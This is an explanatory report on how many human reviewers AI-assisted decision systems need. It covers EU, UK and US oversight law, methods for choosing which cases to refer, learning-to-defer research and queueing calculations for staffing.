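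For regulated products, the Commission can also limit Articles 9 to 15, including the provider's design duties in Article 14, where other EU product law gives equivalent protection. This power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the system even if medical device law replaced some of the manufacturer's duties.

### Solely automated decisions in data protection law

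Data protection law already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract makes the decision necessary, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

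Real human involvement can take a bank's credit decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives the bank a reason to exaggerate what its reviewer does. Under the AI Act, however, a credit-scoring system stays in the high-risk class even if it has a reviewer.

In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human oversight of automated decisions must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The last condition is the most useful for staffing because it gives a way to estimate how long each review should take. If the relevant data for a loan fill ten pages, a reviewer who handles a case every 40 seconds is not considering all of them.

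The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case in 2023. A German credit agency produced scores, and lenders used them to decide whether to grant loans. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't stop the decision from counting as automated if the score has in effect determined the result.

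The UK changed its version of these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows organisations to make significant automated decisions in more situations, as long as they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO confirms that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

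The reform is likely to move some review work from before the decision to after it. A lender that used to have staff approve every refusal may now be able to refuse automatically and have them review only the refusals that applicants contest. It would probably need fewer reviewers, but their cases would be harder, and applicants who did not contest a refusal would get no human review.

### The UK regulator's audit criteria

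The ICO's audit criteria deal with staffing more directly than any of these laws. Under the criteria, organisations should give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and provide enough resource for them to spend appropriate time on their tasks. An agency whose reviewers each handle 30 files a day may be giving each person a manageable caseload but still have too few reviewers overall, if 300 files arrive every day and only four reviewers are on duty.

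The other criteria for reviewers and their work include:

- Placement: the organisation regularly assesses where human review is most appropriate and beneficial.
- Competence: reviewers have appropriate qualifications and adequate training.
- Independence: reviewers can influence decisions at senior level, and both their job descriptions and the organisation's structure show the reporting lines.
- Testing: a written plan sets out the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the error rate the organisation will tolerate. Senior managers receive the results.
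- Records: the log of overrides gives the reason for each one.
- Outsourcing: if another company does the reviews, the organisation checks that they happen at the right stages and as directed.

Other criteria address the harm reviewers can do through bad corrections, which may introduce errors the system would not have made and may corrupt the system if it learns from them. The ICO therefore asks for a way to re-review or overturn decisions, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer". It also suggests mystery shopping, in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

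One optional measure is a fallback for when reviewers find a problem that calls the whole system into question. The organisation can agree how long an alternative, such as manual processing, will run while developers fix the fault. The benefits agency needs twelve reviewers when its system works, but processing all 1,000 decisions manually could take many times that number. The fallback will therefore work only if the agency can borrow staff or let decisions wait.

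Like the standards, the criteria contain no figure, and the ICO presents them as ways to meet its expectations, so an organisation may be able to satisfy the ICO by other means. Under the criteria, though, an ICO auditor can ask whether 150 benefit files a day, at 2.4 minutes each, is a manageable caseload, and compare the answer with the time stamps, the override log and the test results. The ICO also warns that reviews that are not meaningful may breach several articles of the UK GDPR, so a poor answer could have legal consequences.

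### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

Rules like these can fail if the people who write them expect too much of reviewers. The EDPS's 2025 analysis, which is not meant as legal interpretation, examines twelve assumptions that organisations and lawmakers make about oversight. Several are directly relevant to staffing.

One assumption is that a system will hand over the cases it cannot manage. Many systems cannot reliably recognise their own limits, and some have no means of passing a case to a person. As with the side-effect reports described earlier, a staffing plan based only on referred cases may therefore be too small.

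Organisations also assume that reviewers can compensate for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch these errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. Better staffing might have given them more time, but it would have been a poor substitute for fixing the recommendations.

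More staff would have made even less difference where reviewers had no authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The assumption that reviewers can do the task is harder to correct. The EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. A reviewer may be able to judge only whether a result looks acceptable. Explanations do not always help, because a coherent one can make a wrong answer more convincing.

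The EDPS also says that a decision can be automated even when a human makes the final choice. It suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume the system is operating autonomously and apply effective oversight. This agrees with the result in *SCHUFA*, and deployers would benefit much less from appointing a reviewer in name only.

Most of the analysis's remedies require staff time. It recommends stable contracts and healthy working hours, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and review times that vary with the difficulty of the judgement. For work that is not urgent, it also suggests that reviewers record their own view before seeing the system's. It gives no estimate of how much each measure improves oversight, and its examples come from settings as different as aircraft and exam grading. It works well as a checklist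 for a proposed arrangement, but it does not show whether a deployer should spend money on a second reviewer or on better training.

### Rules in the United States

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

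As under the GDPR, involving a qualifying reviewer exempts a decision from the rules, so businesses have an incentive to appoint one. California's definition is more precise than Article 26(2) of the AI Act because it describes the reviewer's tasks as well as their qualities. It sets no minimum time, but a business would struggle to argue that someone had analysed an application and the other relevant information in ten seconds.

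US federal agencies' use of AI is governed by a policy rather than a general statute. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the policy, Memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and accountability, and offer people affected a timely human review where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in some circumstances. The memorandum leaves staffing levels to the agencies, so an agency could have an appeals process that meets the policy on paper but has too long a queue to be useful.

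### Publishing the number of reviewers

The EU's Digital Services Act sets no staffing level for content moderation, but it requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish how many people they use for it. Under Article 42, they must report twice a year and break the figure down by official EU language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support, and give indicators of accuracy for each language. Many of these moderators check posts that software has flagged, which makes them reviewers in the sense used here. When users complain about a decision, Article 20 requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the outcome, so the platform cannot leave it entirely to software.

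The breakdown by language is valuable because a platform can have many moderators in total but too few for a particular language. If only two of a platform's 3,000 moderators read Estonian and 600 Estonian posts a day need review, those two must each review 300 because the others cannot read them.

The figures are less useful for comparing companies. Someone who reads three languages may appear in three rows, and a part-time contractor may count the same as a full-time employee. To check whether a team is large enough for its work, an outsider would need the headcount, the number of cases and the time each one takes. The AI Act will not make this check possible, since Article 26 does not require deployers to publish any staffing figures.

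Disclosure would suit other kinds of AI oversight too. Regulators would not have to set one caseload for every sector, and journalists, researchers and the people affected would have figures to question. A deployer could meet such a duty by publishing the number of reviewers, the cases they handle and the median time per case, all of which it should already have. The main drawback is that organisations might hire people to improve the published number without giving them real authority, so the figures should appear beside a measure of accuracy, as they do under the Digital Services Act.

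### What each regime fixes

"Not stated" means that the organisation decides.

| Regime | Number | Competence | Time | Authority | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Two people for remote biometric identification, with exceptions; otherwise not stated | Necessary competence and training | Not stated, though arguably part of "necessary support" | Necessary authority, with a system that lets people override it | People learn that the system is used on them; no staffing figures |
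| EU GDPR and its guidelines | Not stated | Enough to change the decision | Not stated, but the reviewer should consider all relevant data | Power to change the decision | Information about automated decisions; no staffing figures |
| UK data protection law and ICO criteria | Not stated, but "sufficient resource" | Qualifications and training | Manageable caseload and appropriate time | Independence and influence at senior level | Test results go to senior managers; no public staffing figures |
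| California's automated decision rules | Not stated | Able to interpret and use the output | Not stated, but the reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information | Power to make or change the decision | Notice to consumers; no staffing figures |
| US federal policy, high-impact AI | Not stated | Training for operators | Not stated for routine oversight; appeals must be timely | Suitable oversight and accountability | Public lists of AI uses; no staffing figures |
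| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | Not stated | Qualified staff for complaints | Not stated | Complaints can reverse decisions | Moderators by language, with their qualifications, training and support, and accuracy indicators |

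## Choosing which cases a person reviews

An organisation that cannot check every output has to choose which ones a person sees. It can send reviewers whole categories of cases, the outputs with the lowest confidence scores, a random sample, or a combination of these. The law rarely specifies which outputs a person must review, except in special cases such as matches from remote biometric identification under the AI Act.

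### Four ways to select cases

Suppose an AI system in a public office proposes decisions on 4,800 applications in an eight-hour day and gets 2 per cent of them, or 96, wrong. It gives each proposal a confidence score, meant to indicate how likely the proposal is to be right. The office sends the 10 per cent of cases with the lowest scores to reviewers, who receive 480 a day, or 60 an hour. These cases contain 60 per cent of the errors, or about 58. The other 38 errors are among the 4,320 decisions that nobody reviews.

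The table compares this with three other methods. It assumes that refusals make up a quarter of decisions and contain 40 of the errors, that reviewers correct 70 per cent of the errors they see, and that each review costs €5.

| Method | Reviews a day | Errors reviewers see | Errors they correct | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 4,800 | 96 | 67 | €24,000 |
| Every refusal | 1,200 | 40 | 28 | €6,000 |
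| The 10 per cent with the lowest confidence | 480 | 58 | 40 | €2,400 |
| A random 10 per cent | 480 | 10 | 7 | €2,400 |

Reviewing every case corrects the most errors but costs ten times as much as the office's present method and still misses 29 errors a day. It makes sense when there are few cases or when a single error could be disastrous.

Having people review a fixed category of cases, such as every refusal, is easy to explain to applicants and makes the workload fairly predictable. It also works when the confidence scores are useless, because it doesn't depend on them. But reviewers spend much of their time on refusals that are obviously correct, and wrongful approvals are not reviewed.

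Referring the least confident cases finds the most errors per review, provided that the system errs more often when its scores are low. A random sample finds few errors, since only 2 per cent of its cases are wrong, but it shows how often the system errs when its scores are high. The office could sensibly review all refusals that would cause severe harm, the least confident of the remaining cases, and a small random sample of everything else.

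### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. If p is the chance that the output is wrong, d the detection rate and C the cost of an error, a review saves p × d × C on average. The office should therefore refer a case when this exceeds R, the cost of the review:

p × d × C > R, which is the same as p > R / (d × C)

If reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors, an error costs €500 and a review costs €5, a review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 5 / (0.7 × 500), or about 1.4 per cent. Reviewing an application with a 1 per cent chance of error saves €3.50 on average, which is less than the review costs. At a 5 per cent chance, the review saves €17.50 on average.

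The office's average case has a 2 per cent chance of error, which is above the 1.4 per cent threshold. If the office couldn't tell cases apart, it would do better to review all of them than none, and would gain €9,600 a day after paying for the reviews. With the scores, it can review only the referred cases and gain €17,760 a day, because those are wrong 12 per cent of the time and the others 0.9 per cent. Reviewing the others as well would cost another €21,600 a day and prevent only €13,440 of harm. Some of the unreferred cases may still be above the threshold, so the office should check where its cut-off falls instead of referring 10 per cent of cases because that is a round number.

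The threshold depends heavily on which costs of an error the office counts. If it counts only the €50 it spends on handling a complaint, the threshold rises to 14 per cent and few cases qualify for review. If it counts a €5,000 cost to the applicant, the threshold falls to 0.14 per cent. The impact assessment should provide the cost of an error.

Reviewers also turn some correct outputs into wrong ones. If they do this to 1 per cent of the correct outputs they see, and each mistake costs €500, the threshold doubles to about 2.8 per cent. A drop in the detection rate also raises the threshold. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. The method it proposes takes account of the work an expert has already done, and leaves easy cases to the AI so that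 the expert is still fresh for difficult ones. Poor reviewing makes referral look less worthwhile, but an office may do better to improve the reviewing than to refer fewer cases.

### Learning to defer

The simple rule uses one detection rate for every case, but reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Learning-to-defer methods train a model to choose between deciding a case and passing it to a person, using estimates of how well each would do. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) contrast these methods with rejection learning, which dates back to 1970 and uses only the model's confidence.

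In the basic version of learning to defer, the model refers a case to a person if the person is more likely to be right. Suppose the office receives a faded document that the AI reads correctly 60 per cent of the time and a reviewer 55 per cent. Rejection learning would probably refer it because the AI's confidence is low, but learning to defer would not. If a local rule has just changed, the AI may be right in 90 per cent of the cases it affects and an informed reviewer in 99 per cent. Those cases are worth referring even though the AI's confidence is fairly high.

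To learn this, the model needs past cases with the correct answer and a record of what reviewers decided. Many methods for teams need every reviewer's decision on every training case, which hardly any workplace has because colleagues normally divide the work. Alves and colleagues designed theirs to need only one reviewer's decision per case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) instead consulted experts selectively during training, and matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40 per cent of the queries. This reduces the expert work needed to build a referral rule, but not the daily number of reviews.

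Some methods train the AI and the referral rule together, and do not penalise the AI for mistakes on cases it will pass on, so it can specialise in the cases it keeps. Alves and colleagues argue against this in practice, because the AI does worst on the cases that people normally handle. If half the reviewers were ill, the AI would have to decide cases it had not been trained to decide. A deployer should ask the provider whether a system was trained this way before relying on it, particularly if the number of available reviewers varies.

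### Sharing out limited reviewer time

A rule that assigns each case separately can also give people more reviews than they can do. If one reviewer judged every application better than her colleagues and the AI did, the rule would assign all 4,800 to her.

Alves and colleagues avoid this by assigning each period's cases as a batch. They set the number of cases each reviewer can take from the batch, estimate how likely each reviewer and the AI are to get each case right, and use a solver to find the best assignment for the whole batch. A manager can change the limits from day to day without retraining the models, for example by entering zero for someone on leave.

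The test used synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1 per cent were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and the method distributed these among a second model and nine simulated fraud analysts. Across six scenarios, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average, though in one it did no better than random assignment. A formula generated the analysts' mistakes, and each analyst and the second model received roughly a tenth of the flagged cases. The test therefore shows that choosing who handles each case can reduce the cost of errors, but not how much an office with real staff would gain.

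If a deployment assigns cases by skill, its best reviewer may get the hardest cases and then look worse than her colleagues in a performance review. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone randomly selected cases from time to time, which allows a fair comparison and provides fresh training data.

With a fixed amount of human time, the best cases to refer are those where a person improves the result most. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove this for a setting in which the AI and the person must each handle a set share of the work. Suppose there is time to review two of these three cases:

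| Case | Chance that the AI is right | Chance that the reviewer is right | Gain from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| B | 80% | 98% | 18 points |
| C | 60% | 85% | 25 points |

Referral by low confidence would pick A and C, for a total gain of 35 points. Picking B and C gains 43.

Wu and colleagues express the scarcity of people's time as a shadow price, an amount subtracted from the value of giving someone a case. The price rises until the number of cases fits the time available. Suppose the office's reviewers could handle only 240 cases a day, so the cut-off had to rise to a 5 per cent chance of error. Reviewing a case at the cut-off saves €17.50 and costs €5, so the shadow price is €12.50. The office can use this price to decide what extra staff time is worth. Enough time for 40 more reviews a day would gain it up to €500 a day, after the €5 cost of each review.

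### Adjusting referrals to the queue

The number of incoming cases and the number of available reviewers both vary over time. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe how online platforms typically use two fixed thresholds for a post's estimated harmfulness. The platform removes posts above the higher threshold, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer, so the range sent to reviewers has to be narrow. When many borderline posts arrive at once, fixed thresholds create a long queue. In quiet periods, they leave reviewers with spare time while the AI makes mistakes the reviewers could have caught.

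Lykouris and Weng propose referring a post for human review when the expected harm of leaving it to the AI exceeds the harm from delaying the review of other posts. They estimate the delay from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. They also account for how much posts of the same type vary, so a type that is harmless on average but occasionally terrible may deserve review more than one that is always mildly doubtful.

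Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, also account for changes in the AI's reliability. Their system sends a case to a reviewer when the expected cost of an AI error is at least the review fee plus a congestion price, which is the future cost of making the queue one case longer. If the office's congestion price were €1 on a quiet morning, it would refer cases with at least a 1.7 per cent chance of error. If the price rose to €15 on a busy afternoon, that threshold would rise to 5.7 per cent.

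When the AI becomes less reliable, perhaps because applicants start using a new form, its decisions are more likely to be wrong at the same confidence score. The system should then refer some cases with scores it would previously have accepted. Wang and Rachev prove this only under the condition that the extra risk of error outweighs the extra congestion. Otherwise, congestion could do so much harm that referring fewer cases would be better, even with a less reliable AI.

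They simulated a content moderation centre with ten tasks a minute and five reviewers who each completed 1.2 a minute. The paper gives their total capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five times 1.2 is 6, but the centre could not review everything in either case. The results were:

| Policy | Average cost | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue only | 27.00 | 4.65% |
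| Responds to the queue and to reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% |

The comparison with the fixed threshold is much weaker than it appears. Under that policy, the five reviewers had an average of 0.22 tasks waiting or in progress between them, so they were idle more than 95 per cent of the time. With the paper's costs and arrival rates, standard queueing formulas give a cost of about 24 for a fixed threshold that refers 40 per cent of tasks, slightly lower than the cost of the most sophisticated policy. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. It illustrates well how thresholds should move, but it is weak evidence that an office needs moving thresholds at all, so setting a sensible fixed threshold comes first.

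Wang and Rachev's limit on capacity is more immediately useful. An organisation can work out the minimum number of referrals that keeps the AI's unreviewed errors within its tolerance. If reviewers can't complete that many, no threshold will meet the tolerance without creating a backlog. If the office needs 60 referrals an hour and its reviewers can complete 50, the backlog grows by 80 cases every eight-hour day. Even below the limit, applicants may wait a long time if referrals arrive in bursts.

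A threshold that rises with the queue also reduces oversight automatically when the office is busiest. As in live monitoring, no backlog builds up to reveal a shortage of staff. The office should therefore record how often the threshold rises and how many cases go unreviewed as a result. It should also exempt from the threshold any case that the law or its own impact assessment requires a person to see.

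Besides choosing which cases to refer, an operator can control the queue by spending more on the AI's attempt at a case. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models this for a chatbot backed by human staff, where spending more makes the chatbot more likely to resolve a task without help. The office could do this by paying for a more capable model on types of application with long queues.

### Which case to review first

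The order of review matters when delay causes harm, as with hate speech that stays online. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) studied content moderation in which an AI filter removes clearly safe posts from the queue and a classifier sorts the rest by type. Which post a reviewer sees next depends on how much harm a delay causes for each type and how quickly people can review that type.

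Lee and colleagues use the classifier's known error rates to calculate the average cost of delaying a case with each label, whereas a naive system treats the labels as correct. For example, delaying an urgent application might cost €10 an hour and delaying a routine one €1. If one in ten applications labelled routine is actually urgent, delaying an application with that label costs €1.90 an hour on average, almost twice the €1 a naive system would use.

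In simulations with real online comments, this correction closed about 30 per cent of the gap in delay costs between the naive system and an ideal one that knew every comment's true type. Lee and colleagues also compared 500 versions of the classifier. Among versions with similar accuracy, delay costs differed by up to 15 to 20 per cent, and some less accurate versions had lower costs. The simulated reviewers worked at almost full capacity, when the order of review matters most, and the delay costs were assumed. Still, a deployer choosing between two AI systems should compare the queues they would create as well as their accuracy.

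### Errors with high confidence

Better thresholds and better ordering will not catch the office's 38 unreferred errors if those errors have high confidence scores. Such errors can be common. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as the confidence score. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, unanimous answers were right only 79 per cent of the time for one model and 68 per cent for another. At the office's costs, a 21 per cent chance of error is about 15 times the threshold for referral, yet a rule that treated full agreement as certainty would never refer these answers.

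One solution is to learn from experience how reliable each score is, but the system in this study finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it, and only after the case has waited in the queue. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to find no errors, the system may stop referring such cases, leaving it with no evidence that could correct its estimate.

Saketos and colleagues counter this by assuming the AI is less accurate than the reviews so far suggest, and they relax the assumption as reviews accumulate. Like Wang and Rachev's system, theirs weighs the expected cost of an error against the current queue. In tests with 100,000 questions, the best version's costs were in every case the closest to those of an ideal policy given the true accuracy from the start. On the medical questions, a system that took the agreement score at face value had 20 to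 65 times as much extra cost. On two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, taking it at face value worked about as well as the main version of the learning method. The experts in the tests were always right, so the system would learn more slowly from real reviewers and would sometimes learn the wrong thing.

Another option is to run several versions of the AI and have people review the cases where they disagree, but this misses any mistakes that all the versions share. In *Beyond accuracy*, eight configurations of OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. They disagreed on 24 per cent of the 1,199 questions that all eight had labelled. Referring only those questions would have left the other 908 unreviewed, including 191 (21 per cent) where human coders had chosen a different label from the AI. Some of these 191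 may be the coders' mistakes or questions that fit two topics.

A random sample can find confident errors because it ignores the score. The difficulty is the number of checks needed when a fault is rare. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, the chance that n random cases include at least one example is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of finding the fault at least once reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 reviews. As a rule of thumb, the number of reviews needed is three divided by the frequency of the fault. At €5 a review, the office would spend €15,000. At 100 cases a day, the reviews would take 30 working days, during which the fault would affect about 144 applications. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognised it only 70 per cent of the time, they would need nearly 4,300 reviews.

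The office can check far fewer cases if it can guess where to look. Suppose a fault affects a tenth of applicants with foreign qualifications, who make up 1 per cent of all applicants. The fault affects only one case in 1,000 overall, but 29 random checks within this group would have a 95 per cent chance of finding an example. The impact assessment should suggest which groups to sample more heavily. The office should also sample some cases from the whole pool, to catch faults that nobody has thought of.

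The referral rule also depends on the general sample. Without the sample, the office would have no estimate of the errors among the cases it did not refer, so it could not know that its referrals contain 60 per cent of the errors.

### How settings change what reviewers see

A seemingly minor change to the AI system can greatly change how many cases a referral rule sends to reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* also tested a rule that flagged any output with a score below 0.99. The eight configurations had almost the same accuracy, from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but the share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent. An office with 4,800 applications a day would have to review between 43 and 1,968 of them, depending on the configuration.

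In the standard configuration, the rule flagged 36 per cent of outputs, and the rest were 83.6 per cent accurate, compared with 69.6 per cent for the full set. When the model had to reason step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9 per cent, and the remaining outputs were hardly more accurate than the full set. This may be partly because the score in that configuration came from a point in the text before the final answer. An office could easily make the same mistake, and its reviewers would notice only that they had less to do. It should therefore compare the referral rate and the errors in a random sample before and after any change to the model, the instructions or the way it calculates the score.

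The mix of cases can also affect how well people review them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that deferral methods tend to refer types of case that were rare in the training data. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Methods that referred about 10 per cent of all images referred 38 to 48 per cent of those with a collapsed lung. A hospital may well want these images referred, but when the researchers removed most examples of one type of galaxy from another training set, that type made up about 90 per cent of the referrals under two of the three methods.

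Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each. People whose images were 90 per cent smooth galaxies classified 62 per cent of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw an even mix. Their lower accuracy on the common type is surprising because studies of airport screening and mammography have found that people miss rare targets. The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after a long run of identical ones. The participants were online volunteers who received a small payment and no feedback, so trained reviewers may behave differently. The researchers propose telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which an office could try at almost no cost.

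## From workload to number of reviewers

The office in the previous section sends 480 of its 4,800 daily cases to reviewers, or 60 an hour. To work out how many reviewers it needs, the office has to know how long a review takes and how long a case can wait. It also has to allow for leave, training and other paid time not spent on reviews.

### Why five reviewers are too few

Suppose a review takes five minutes on average. The offered load is the number of referrals per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes:

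a = λ × L = 60 × 5/60 = 5

Here λ (lambda) is the number of referrals per hour, L is the time for one review and a is the offered load. A load of 5 means that the work keeps five people busy on average, so the deployment needs more than five on duty.

Five people could keep up if a case arrived exactly once a minute and every review took exactly five minutes. But real cases arrive irregularly. If only 50 arrive in one hour, the reviewers are idle for a combined 50 minutes, which they cannot save for later. If 70 arrive in the next hour, ten are left over. The queue therefore tends to grow. If the office opened with no backlog, about 20 cases would be waiting on average after eight hours. If it carried the backlog over from day to day, the average would rise without limit.

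The office therefore needs more reviewers than its offered load. With six reviewers on duty, their utilisation (the offered load divided by the number of reviewers on duty) is 83 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent of their time lets them catch up after a busy spell.

### How long cases wait

The standard model of a queue with several servers is called M/M/c. The first M means that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. The second M means that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The c is the number of reviewers, who share a single queue and take the oldest case first.

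The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a case has to wait. It is named after Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges. In the form used by van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, a survey of the mathematics of large queues, it is

P = (aᶜ/c!) / [(1 − ρ) × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!) + aᶜ/c!]

where P is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy, ρ (rho) is the utilisation, a/c, and c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1. The formula applies only when c is greater than a. The average wait, W, follows from P:

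W = P × L / (c − a)

With seven reviewers, aᶜ/c! is 15.5 and the sum in the round brackets is 113.1, so P is 15.5 / (0.286 × 113.1 + 15.5), or 0.32. The average wait, including cases that do not wait, is 0.32 × 5 / 2, or 0.8 minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Cases that wait | Average wait | Cases that wait more than five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Nearly all, eventually | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |
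| 6 | 83% | 59% | 2.9 minutes | 22% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 0.8 minutes | 4% |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 0.3 minutes | 1% |

Each extra reviewer helps less than the one before. For every hour on duty, the seventh saves about two hours of waiting in total across all cases, and the eighth saves about half an hour. An eighth reviewer may be worth paying for if the waiting cases are blocked card payments, but even the seventh is hard to justify if they are applications that take a week to process anyway.

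Work that can wait until tomorrow needs much less spare capacity. The benefits agency from earlier has 67 hours of reviews a day and twelve reviewers who supply 72 hours, a utilisation of 93 per cent. This would be risky for urgent decisions, but a benefit file can wait overnight, so the agency mainly needs its capacity to exceed the workload over a week or two.

### From people on duty to people employed

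Seven reviewers on duty means more than seven on the payroll. Call centres have the same problem and call the lost time "shrinkage". Call Centre Helper's *What is Call Centre Shrinkage and How to Calculate It?* works through a year of 260 working days in which leave, public holidays, sickness, training, meetings, breaks and other activities take up 84.5 days, or 32.5 per cent. Another example, from the trade site TMCnet, comes to 28.8 per cent. If the office loses 30 per cent, it needs

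7 / (1 − 0.30) = 10 employees

Adding 30 per cent to seven is a common mistake. It gives nine people, who supply only 6.3 reviewers on average if each is available 70 per cent of the time. A small change in the percentage also matters. If people were unavailable 32.5 per cent of the time instead of 30, the office would need eleven people instead of ten.

The benefits agency assumed that each reviewer has six hours a day for checking, which already leaves room for breaks and meetings. To avoid subtracting that time twice, it should now allow only for whole days away. In Call Centre Helper's example, leave, holidays, sickness, other absence and training come to about 18 per cent. At that rate, the agency would need 15 employees to keep 12 on duty.

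A manager can schedule training for a quiet afternoon but can't predict when reviewers will be ill. If one of the seven reviewers on the rota is ill, the average wait rises from 0.8 to 2.9 minutes. If two are ill, the queue grows all day. A small team therefore needs a trained stand-in, even if its average staffing seems sufficient.

The office now pays ten people to do five people's worth of reviewing, which also affects which cases are worth reviewing. If the €5 cost of a review in the previous section covered only five minutes' pay, the average cost is actually €10, and a case needs a 2.9 per cent chance of error to be worth reviewing, instead of 1.4 per cent.

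### Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity

If the office reviewed all 600 cases an hour, the offered load would be 50. It would need fewer than 70 reviewers, because random variation grows more slowly than the workload. The number of cases that need a reviewer at any moment typically varies by roughly the square root of the load, which is about 2 either way for a load of 5 and about 7 for a load of 50.

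The square-root staffing rule sets the spare capacity in proportion to this variation:

c = a + β√a

The planner chooses β (beta) according to how much waiting is acceptable. With β = 1, a load of 5 requires about seven reviewers and a load of 50 requires about 57. Those 57 would be busy 88 per cent of the time, yet cases would wait only about 11 seconds on average. If 30 per cent of paid time is lost, the office would have to employ 82 people for the load of 50, a little over eight times as many as for the load of 5, although the load is ten times as large.

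The rule is an approximation and works best for large teams. In a very large team, β = 1 means that about 22 per cent of cases wait. The Erlang C formula gives 25 per cent for the team of 57 reviewers and 32 per cent for the team of seven. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) proves that simpler bounds on the formula converge on its exact value as the system grows. For a small team, calculating Erlang C directly in a spreadsheet is quick and safer than using the rule.

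The saving also depends on a shared queue. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues point out that with separate queues, one server can be idle while cases pile up at another. Ten offices of this size with seven reviewers each would employ 70 people, 13 more than a single pool would need, and their cases would wait four times as long. Specialisation has the same effect. If only certain reviewers can read a language or judge a type of case, the organisation has several small teams and should calculate staffing for each.

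### When referrals double

Suppose a fault lowers the AI system's confidence in many cases, and referrals double from 60 to 120 an hour. Seven reviewers who take five minutes a case can complete 84 an hour, so the backlog grows by 36 an hour. After four hours, 144 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait about an hour and 40 minutes. Once the fault is fixed, the reviewers can complete 24 more cases an hour than arrive, so they clear the backlog in another six hours, ten hours after the fault began.

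The office would need about 13 reviewers on duty to handle the extra referrals at the normal pace, but it employs only ten. Wang and Rachev recommend planning for such peaks, because repairing a model can take days or weeks while its referral threshold can change at once. If the fault were present only a tenth of the time, the office would average 66 referrals an hour, below its capacity of 84, so it would eventually catch up.

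If reviewers cut each review to 3.5 minutes, the backlog would no longer grow by 36 cases an hour, because seven people would then complete 120 cases an hour. But they would be at 100 per cent utilisation, where the queue can still grow without limit. To restore the spare capacity they had before the fault, they would have to cut each review to 2.5 minutes.

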